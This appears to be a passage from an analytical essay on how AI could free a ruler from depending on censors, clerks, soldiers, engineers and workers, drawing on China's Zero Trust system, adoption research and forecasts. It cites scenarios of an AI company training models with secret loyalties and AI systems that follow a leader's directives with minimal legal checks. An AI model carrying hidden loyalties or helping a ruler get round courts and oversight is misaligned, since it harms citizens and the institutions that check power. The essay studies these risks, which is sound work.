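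Zero Trust ran in only 30 relatively poor and remote counties and cities, about 1% of China's administrative areas. One researcher said this was meant to avoid large-scale resistance, especially from the most powerful bureaucrats. The system still met resistance, and by the time of the report, Mayang county, Li county and the city of Huaihua, all in Hunan province, had switched it off. Zhang Yi, a party discipline official in Ningxiang, said his agency was one of the few still using it and was under "enormous pressure". The researchers saw little or no hope of extending it nationwide.

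A researcher told Chen that the system was right in most cases, but gave no error rate. It was also bad at explaining its conclusions, so people had to check them. In Xiushui county, Jiangxi, some officials questioned its access to sensitive databases because no law or regulation authorised a computer to read them. A discipline official there said nobody wanted to hand over data, but people usually complied with "a bit of pressure".

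Gunitsky thinks the system probably worked too well for local governments to tolerate. The evidence that its users came under pressure is good, because Zhang said so under his own name. The reasons are less certain, because the governments that switched it off did not explain why. The system also did not catch an extraordinary number of people. The party disciplined more than 1.4 million members and officials over the same period, so about 14,000 cases might have been expected in 1% of the country without any special software. Officials may have feared what the system could find more than what it had found. Some may also have sincerely objected to unexplained accusations generated by software that no law authorised.

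Zero Trust only monitored officials, so honest ones had relatively little to fear from it. Software that replaced officials would threaten the jobs of honest ones too, so more of them might resist it.

### Why a working system may go unused

Insiders can obstruct a system without openly opposing it, because it needs their data and their knowledge of how the work is done. China's plan to give people and companies social credit ratings ran into this problem. The Wire China (2023) reported that by late 2023 the plan had stalled or was even fizzling out because of bureaucratic pushback, inconsistent standards and departments that didn't share their data.

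Old and incomplete records cause delays even when everyone cooperates. The British government estimated that 28% of its central computer systems were outdated in 2024. An AI agent can use paper records only after someone has scanned them.

Law and procurement are slow partly because their procedures assume a buyer can fully describe a product before paying for it, but AI developers usually improve a system through repeated trials. People interviewed for *AI Adoption Across Mission-Driven Organizations* (2025) complained that approval processes were poorly suited to this, and one said his organisation struggled to attract qualified AI engineers. Governments often have the same trouble because they also tend to pay less than technology companies.

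Liability gives managers another reason to wait. The ministry can blame a clerk who signs a wrong decision, but if an AI agent makes that decision, the blame may fall on the manager who approved the agent.

These obstacles can matter more than the quality of the AI. *The Deployment Wall* (2026) cites a standard theory of technology adoption, which holds that a better technology in an unprepared organisation does worse than an inferior technology in a prepared one. If so, a new model may do little for a ministry that has not yet learned to use existing models.

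### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case for slow change. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world gradually. It distinguishes four stages: inventing a method, turning it into a product, early adoption by individuals, and adaptation by organisations and laws. For a tax office, these might be a language model, an agent that prepares tax demands, clerks who use the agent, and a new procedure in which no clerk has to approve anything. Until the fourth stage, the clerks can still stop the office's work by withholding approval.

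Factories took about 40 years to get large productivity gains from electricity after the first power stations opened in the 1880s. In a steam-powered factory, one engine drove all the machines through shafts and belts. Many owners replaced the engine with a large electric motor, which changed little. The large gains came after owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. In *On the Dynamo and Email*, Newport summarises economist Paul David's research on this delay and notes that the better design seems obvious in hindsight.

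Governments can take even longer. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, notes that air traffic control still relies on mid-20th-century technology, although everyone can see the drawbacks. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against confusing access with use. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, less than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, Narayanan adds that about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

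Narayanan also mentions radiology. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Forecasters still expect the profession to grow for decades, and Narayanan says the reason does not seem to be any identified skill that radiologists have and AI lacks.

Since then, Narayanan and Kapoor have worked with others on measuring AI agents' reliability separately from their accuracy, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026). Reliability affects how many staff an agent can replace. Suppose two agents each decide 95% of benefit claims correctly. If the first always fails on claims from self-employed people, the office can send those claims to a few clerks. If the second fails at random, clerks have to check every claim, and the office still needs most of its staff.

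*AI is not normal technology* argues that AI's gradual early impact does not prove it will behave like earlier technologies. This is a fair point, because AI agents can clean up records, write software and help a ministry rearrange its work, whereas electric motors could not redesign a factory. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the debate, reports that people who expect rapid change think advanced AI will solve its own deployment problems in this way.

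Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the limits lie outside the AI, so it cannot remove them by improving its design. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. Claude already leads some of Anthropic's research, so this looks more likely than it did when they wrote.

But for a ruler, many of those outside limits are his own government's rules. Suppose a government wants AI agents to take over a benefits office and must finish each step before starting the next. The table gives invented but plausible times in months.

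| Step | Normal procedure | AI helps with the desk work | The ruler also waives the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the software | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean and connect the records | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| Tender and security review | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Change the law | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Trial period | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| Total | 48 | 35 | 9 |

AI alone saves 13 months, and ignoring procedures saves the ruler another 26, though a shorter trial makes a failure like Robodebt more likely. Past delays in companies and democracies may therefore be a poor guide to how long a dictator would have to wait.

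### What a determined ruler can do

A ruler can punish officials who obstruct him. In 2024, Chinese disciplinary bodies penalised 462,000 people for corruption and misconduct at the grassroots level, according to China Daily (2025). That is more than 50 times as many as Zero Trust caught in about seven years. Xi Jinping could probably have made Mayang county keep the system if he had cared enough.

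A similar system did better with support from the top. *From big data to higher bureaucratic capacity* (Zhu, Xiao and Wu, 2022) describes a platform that compared government records in an unnamed province in central China. It draws on 57 interviews from 2018 and 2019, around the time other governments were abandoning Zero Trust. Party discipline commissions ran the platform to stop officials and others from stealing money meant for the poor. In one county it found more than 20,000 suspicious cases, and one prefecture used it to penalise 139 officials in six months.

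Zhu and colleagues argue that the platform depended on Beijing's campaigns against poverty and corruption, because without them the commissions might not have had enough authority to make other departments share data. Even so, many departments did not take part, and updates could take weeks. The platform also had little power over senior officials, and local governments still decided whether to punish anyone.

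This kind of monitoring has since spread. By March 2025, about two months after DeepSeek released its R1 model, local discipline commissions were using the company's technology to look for fraud. RSIS's *AI-Powered Anti-Corruption Drive* reports that in one case it took 72 hours to uncover a bribery network that used 20 shell companies, a job that would have taken three months by hand. *China to Deploy AI to Detect Corruption in Bidding on Public Projects* (Chen and Woo, 2026) reports that eight national agencies told officials in February 2026 to use AI to look for corruption in public tenders.

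Resistance to Zero Trust may therefore have delayed national use of such software by about seven years. Officials also face a narrower system, since the 2026 guidelines cover tenders but not their families' savings. Some of the old obstacles remain, as a law professor quoted in *AI, big data to be deployed to fight graft* (Yang, 2026) still wanted better connections between databases and clearer legal limits.

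A crisis can shorten procedures much more. China published its plan for social credit in 2014 and was still struggling with it nine years later. The city of Hangzhou introduced a Covid health code in February 2020, and within three weeks more than 200 cities were using the codes. The codes were much simpler than social credit, but they also needed data from different bodies. *The big data bureau*, a book chapter on Chinese government technology, notes that countries with different political systems all seem to have used big data against Covid-19.

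Someone who seizes power could also leave the old ministries alone and create new agencies alongside them. He would not need to develop everything himself, because Chinese companies sell complete surveillance systems. Carrozza and colleagues argue that these give aspiring autocrats a shortcut to capabilities that China took decades to build.

However, new agencies soon have insiders of their own. Guizhou province created an agency to develop its use of big data. In February 2025 investigators opened a corruption case against a former director, the second head of the agency to be investigated in less than seven months, according to Caixin's *Former Provincial Big Data Official Investigated for Corruption* (2025). A ruler who bypasses his old officials may gain a few years before new ones learn to protect themselves.

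### How quickly are governments adopting AI?

AI is spreading quickly by historical standards. *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) says that 40% of American employees used AI at work in 2025, up from 20% in 2023, and that AI reached a level of adoption in two years that took the internet about five. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) calculates that adoption by organisations has grown by about 27% a year in European Union figures, which would double it in about three years, and 52% a year in a shorter OECD series, which would double it in less than two.

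Governments are also adopting AI quickly. The US Government Accountability Office found that 11 federal agencies reported 1,110 uses of AI in 2024, nearly twice as many as in 2023. Their uses of generative AI rose from 32 to 282. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched a website offering AI models to about 3 million military and civilian staff. The UAE's two-year timetable is more ambitious because it covers the work itself, not just access to tools.

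None of these figures counts decisions that AI makes without a person's approval. *The Agentic Economy* warns that a firm counts as using AI if it applies it in just one function, which is very different from handing work over to agents. The figures that show fast adoption therefore show that its early stages have become shorter, but they provide little evidence about the last one. The US government's recent staff cuts are no better as a measure, because AI took over little of the work.

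### Delays that end and checks that can hold

A ruler can remove some obstacles with time or money, by cleaning up bad records, finishing a tender or training his staff. But a court, union or legislature may be able to refuse him for as long as it keeps its independence.

The Netherlands had a system similar to Zero Trust, called SyRI, which combined records from several public bodies to find people who might be committing welfare fraud. Unlike Zero Trust, SyRI was authorized by law. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law violated the right to private life, a problem that better data or a faster computer would not have fixed. The government did not appeal.

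Unions can use workers' current bargaining power to protect it for the future, but they may have none left if they wait until the machines are working. In October 2024, dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts went on strike for three days, partly over automation. They won a contract that forbids fully automated equipment until 2030. They could do this only because the ports still needed them.

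Elected bodies can also stop a technology before anyone uses it. In November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted to let police kill people with remote-controlled robots in extreme cases. It reversed the decision a week later, after public protests. Reversing the vote was much easier than it would have been to take the robots away from a police force that relied on them.

A ruler can also remove these checks, though this is usually harder politically than waiving a tender. In March 2025 President Trump ordered many federal agencies to end collective bargaining, which took union protection from hundreds of thousands of employees. In China, where courts and unions do not act independently of the party, quiet obstruction by officials may be one of the few checks left. Such obstruction protects corrupt officials as well as honest people, as Zero Trust showed, but it could also slow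 a purge.

### Where delay will last longest

Senior officials, ministers and generals can probably delay their own replacement the longest, because they help decide which systems the government buys and whom those systems watch. Zero Trust's designers kept it away from the most powerful bureaucrats, and Zhu and colleagues' platform had little effect on senior officials. Soldiers may also keep their jobs for a long time in peacetime, but a war can change this quickly, as it has in Ukraine. Safety rules help protect the jobs of workers such as air traffic controllers and power station operators. Even a dictator might hesitate to waive these rules, because a failure could cut off his own electricity.

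Censors and propagandists have much less protection. Most Chinese censors work for private companies that can change their software without a new law, and a mistaken deletion rarely creates liability. Replacing engineers may meet the least resistance, because they like the tools and are voluntarily automating much of their own work. Junior clerks are in between. Their protection depends mostly on laws that require a person's approval, so they could keep their jobs for many years in Germany but lose them quickly in a monarchy.

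The earliest sign that institutions were losing their ability to delay replacement might be a change in how officials approve AI's decisions. If officials who used to spend ten minutes on each case now spend twenty seconds and almost never overrule the AI, their approval has become a formality that a ruler could drop without slowing anything down. Governments could publish review times and overrule rates, but outsiders will probably learn them only from leaks or lawsuits.

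Another sign would be a shorter gap between the release of a model and its use for decisions that no person has to approve. Chinese investigators began using DeepSeek's technology within about two months, but people still made the decisions. It would be more worrying if a government gave a new model the power to stop benefits or freeze bank accounts within weeks, without a crisis to explain the hurry. The most serious sign would be a government keeping its system running after losing a case like the one in The Hague.

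## In what order the dependences could end

AI may be able to do a group's work years before a ruler can manage without its members, because institutions delay some changes much more than others. The table compares the groups as of December 2026. The third column applies the refusal test to a crisis lasting a week or two.

| Group | What AI does now | Would their refusal stop the function? | Who would gain the power to refuse | What could delay the change |
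|---|---|---|---|---|
| Censors and propagandists | Scans posts, writes propaganda, presents some news | No, though new scandals would spread | Officials who set the rules, engineers | Very little |
| Policy advisers | Compares policies, lists objections | No | Whoever configures the AI | Very little |
| Police who watch | Recognises faces, tracks phones, reads messages | No for known opponents, partly for new ones | Engineers, telephone companies | Independent courts |
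| Clerks | Drafts, summarises, decides some simple cases | Yes, in most offices | Engineers, model suppliers | Laws that require a person's approval, old records |
| Engineers | Writes code, fixes some faults | Probably, after days or weeks | Model suppliers | Very little |
| Soldiers | Helps steer and aim some machines | Yes, within about a day | Robot crews, factory workers | Peacetime habits |
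| Police who arrest | Helps find suspects | Yes, at once | Commanders of foreign forces, later robot crews | Public protest, elected bodies |
| Physical workers | Runs some vehicles and machines | Yes, within hours or days | Repair and data-centre crews | Years of construction, union contracts |
| Taxpayers | Earns profits that supply very little revenue so far | Not that quickly, but it would within months | AI companies | Slow growth of AI profits |
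| Ministers with followers | Gives advice, drafts orders | Often, if their followers refuse too | Officials further down | Ministers' influence over what the state buys |
| Chip makers | Helps design chips | No, but it would after some years | Suppliers of machines and materials | Years of construction |

Rulers could stop depending on these people in roughly this order:

1. Censors, propagandists and policy advisers
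2. Police who watch known opponents
3. Clerks who handle routine cases
4. Engineers who keep existing systems running
5. Soldiers, for a quick seizure of the capital
6. Police and soldiers, for arresting people and occupying cities
7. Physical workers and taxpayers
8. Chip makers

A ruler can safely dismiss ministers and party bosses only when their followers no longer matter, so these leaders have no fixed place in this order.

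First-line censors and police analysts fairly clearly take the first two places, because a government with good software could already get through a short crisis without them. It is also fairly safe to put arrests and occupation much later, since no government has shown that its machines can search homes and hold prisoners. Clerks should come before most physical workers, because a government can copy software far faster than it can rebuild a railway.

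The middle of the list is more contested. Laws protect clerks, while a war can speed up the automation of an army, so a country at war could automate much of its fighting before it let software refuse a benefit claim. Engineers might come later than fourth if AI turns out to be unable to repair the faults that matter most. The place of soldiers depends on how much force a ruler needs. A few automated battalions might be enough to seize a capital if most commanders stayed in their barracks, but Steckler's doubts about how quickly armies change are a reason to put even this step later.

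### Desk work first, force later, production last?

Broadly, a ruler's dependence on people could end first for desk work, later for physical force, and last for production and hardware. This simple order has exceptions that could decide whether the ruler survives.

Some desk workers are hard to replace because of their authority rather than their skill, as Kapp found at the central bank. Some uses of physical force are also easier to automate than others. Machines can disperse or kill a crowd long before they can arrest its members, so a ruler willing to kill protesters could stop depending on riot police sooner than one who was not. Some production work, such as connecting telephone calls, was automated early because repeating a few actions under controlled conditions is much easier to automate than repairing a storm-damaged power line.

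Hardware will probably stay hard to replace the longest, because so few companies can make or supply it. In early 2026, Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value, according to Governing Transformative AI's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. TSMC made around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google controlled over two thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. The cloud companies could hurt a ruler much sooner than the chip makers could.

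The gap between desk work and physical work may widen for a while. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that if AI speeds up research, progress will accelerate most in fields that depend on reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science. Fields that need slow or expensive experiments will accelerate less, probably including some robotics research, because robots have to be tested in real buildings. Institutions with fixed schedules will lag too. In 2020 the US drug regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out.

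Forethought suggests that once AI can automate research into both software and hardware, many dangerous capabilities could appear at around the same time. If so, a ruler might be able to replace clerks, soldiers and electricity workers within a few years of one another. The groups replaced last would then have little time to use their remaining power.

### Why it matters who comes last

Two simple models from economics help to explain what happens when a ruler has replaced most groups but not all of them. Both give each necessary task a quality, *q*, between 0 (nobody does it) and 1 (someone does it perfectly). In a weak-link model, output depends only on the worst task:

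output = min(*q*₁, *q*₂, …, *q*ₙ)

In an O-ring model, output is the product of all the tasks:

output = *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ

The economist Michael Kremer introduced the O-ring model in 1993 and named it after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* applies the model to single jobs, where tasks depend on one another. For example, a programmer whose code only partly works has not done most of the job.

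Suppose a state needs six groups: censors, clerks, police, soldiers, power workers and engineers, each working at a quality of 0.8. The O-ring model multiplies these qualities, so the state's output is 0.8⁶, or about 0.26. If machines then replace every group except the engineers and work at a quality of 0.95, output rises to 0.95⁵ × 0.8, or about 0.62.

If all the engineers stop work, output falls to zero, just as it would have before. The ruler has automated five of the six groups and still fails the refusal test for the state as a whole. An engineers' strike would also reduce output by 0.62 instead of 0.26, so each engineer has more than twice as much leverage. In the weak-link model, however, the engineers' 0.8 would limit output both before and after the automation, so their strike would reduce output by the same amount in both cases.

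Recent research supports the idea that automation can make the remaining workers more valuable. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) finds that partial automation can raise workers' income because it increases the value of the tasks that still limit production. *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) finds that productivity is particularly sensitive to bottleneck tasks that few people do. Rotterdam's container lashers had power because they did a task of this kind.

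But the engineers in the example are also easier to control than the six groups were together. A yearly loyalty bonus of $50,000 each would cost $500 million for the 10,000 engineers, compared with $3 billion for the 60,000 people in the six groups. At East Germany's ratio of one watcher for every 59 people, the ruler would need about 170 watchers instead of more than 1,000. He could also focus all his research on replacing one group.

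With fewer groups, a refusal is also less likely. If each of the six had an independent 10% chance of refusing in a crisis, the chance that at least one would refuse is 47%. With only the engineers left, it is 10%. The real drop could be larger, because one group's refusal often encourages another's, as it probably did in Berlin in 1920. It would not have that effect on machines.

In both models, a ruler needs every group more than real rulers do. A single zero in the O-ring formula makes the whole product zero, yet Myanmar's generals survived mass strikes. The formula suits a single chain of tasks, such as collecting money and paying soldiers with it, better than it suits everything a state does.

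The order matters because it determines which group will be the last able to refuse the ruler. An army of conscripts would include people with relatives in almost every town. A few thousand engineers or a foreign supplier may have little in common with the public, and might settle for higher pay or a trade deal. The order also affects whether groups the ruler still needs can protect those he can already replace. For example, electricity workers could strike to defend a law that requires clerks to approve decisions, but only while the grid still needs those workers.

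Several of these dependences may also end together. Gans and Goldfarb find that automating one task changes how much an organisation gains from automating others, so it may make sense to automate several at once even if the machines improve gradually. After Iran's government installed cameras to detect unveiled women, a machine that could impound cars would have been worth more to it than before. Similarly, a ruler who has automated his surveillance has a stronger reason to buy robots that can act on what it finds.

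### An autocrat, an elected leader and an AI company

An established autocrat controls the police and the army, so the greatest danger often comes from his own generals and ministers. He would probably first use AI to watch them, then build a small automated guard, and only later shrink the rest of his forces. Building the guard is risky because generals who expect to lose their power may act against him before it is ready. Replacing clerks and workers is less urgent, particularly if he has oil money.

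An elected leader who wants more power than the law allows already commands officials and soldiers, but they may refuse unlawful orders. He would therefore gain most from replacing civil servants first, then the troops who could reach the capital. He also needs AI that will carry out his orders. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president demands that AI systems across the government put his directives first and make only minimal legal checks. Some officials resign in protest, but the courts allow the plan to proceed.

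The leader of an AI company would start with engineers, who come fourth in the general order. The company's staff are most likely to notice a secret loyalty in its models, and the leader can replace them without approval from a parliament or a general. In another of Forethought's scenarios, a company trains an AI to replace senior engineers and follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits as well, but managers decide these would harm productivity. The AI would obey an order to build secret loyalties into the next model, as long as that was legal.

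After that, the company would face much harder obstacles. It has no police or army, so it would have to get secretly loyal models into someone else's forces or find an ally in government. It would also start with far fewer resources than a large state. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that no company earns as much as 1% of world GDP.

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), by a writer on the online forum LessWrong, gives the most detailed recent estimates of who might succeed. It puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people, arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Most of the risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and a democratic head of government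 who joins forces with a leading AI company. Routes in which a company leader acts without a head of government add up to only about 8%, mainly because the company's own government can see the danger and has the means to stop it.

These numbers combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. The model may make the numbers more consistent, but it adds no independent evidence, and nonplus gives wide ranges. The 23% also takes the two assumptions as given. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that both would hold would get only about 12% from this part of the risk. The figure also leaves out a dictator who replaced his own army and officials but never controlled anything beyond his borders.

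The comparison between routes is more useful than the total. It suggests that the greatest danger comes from people who already command a state, because they could use its soldiers and officials without first having to replace them. An alliance between a head of government and an AI company is especially worrying, because the leader could supply the legal authority and armed forces that the company lacks, while the company could supply the models and engineers.

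### How soon could it happen?

No major forecast gives a date for each group, but several are relevant to desk work. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) from April and May 2026. Respondents forecast when most of the panel would agree that AI could outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. AI would have to do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

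The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. If it does happen, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median date is 2047. Multiplying the experts' figures gives a rough overall chance of 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

But a ruler does not need AI this good. He can replace most censors and clerks with AI that does their work adequately, even if that AI designs buildings poorly. He might also pay ten times a clerk's wages for AI that keeps the tax office open during a strike. AI could therefore meet his needs for most desk work many years before it meets the panel's definition.

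The panel's dates may also be too late. In the same survey, the median expert did not expect AI to succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a person eight hours until 2030, and the median superforecaster said 2028. They expected AI to reach tasks of three to four hours by the end of 2026. An Anthropic model reached three hours and six minutes before the survey closed.

Underestimates like this have been common. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that their predictions would have been fairly accurate if people had assumed that anything promised within six months would take six to 18 months.

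Some forecasts were too fast, though. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), by two of the scenario's writers, found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. A preliminary update in July raised this to about 75%. At that rate, a year of progress in the scenario takes 16 months. These results suggest that AI could do most routine desk work for a ruler well before 2050, and quite possibly around 2030.

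*Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from the same forecasting group, defines an "Automated Coder" as AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group moved its expected dates for this milestone slightly earlier in the update. A ruler might still be unable to ignore a strike by engineers after the milestone, because a company could value AI more than its engineers and still need them to fix faults that AI can't.

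These forecasts are much less useful for the second half of the order, because they do not predict when robots will be able to arrest a crowd or repair a power station. They also don't account for whether governments will let AI do what it is capable of. Institutional friction could delay the replacement of clerks by years beyond the forecast dates, though a ruler who can ignore his own laws would face less of it.

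### Would watching people be enough?

A ruler may never need to replace most of these groups if he can stop their members from refusing together. *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) describes how a totalitarian state could assign an AI agent to every citizen. The agent would watch the citizen's online activity and conversations with AI, and perhaps listen to them talk to other people. If it noticed early signs of disloyalty, it could warn the person or report them to the authorities.

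This would make it very hard to organise anything in private, even if the surveillance missed most conversations. Suppose that planning a strike takes 100 conversations. If each has a 1% chance of reaching the authorities, the plan stays secret 37% of the time. If the chance is 5%, it stays secret less than 1% of the time.

Monitoring is also available now and costs much less than building robots that could do people's work. It would take power from people in a different order. Officials who resist alone and in secret could lose their power first, followed by unions and plotters. Crowds that gather with little planning, as in China's Covid protests of 2022, would keep their power longest.

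For many rulers, monitoring may well be enough for years at a time, but it is weakest in the kind of crisis that ends regimes, when a ruler needs people to do something dangerous or shameful. In Moscow in August 1991, better surveillance could have shown the plotters which commanders were stalling, but they would still have needed other troops to storm the parliament.
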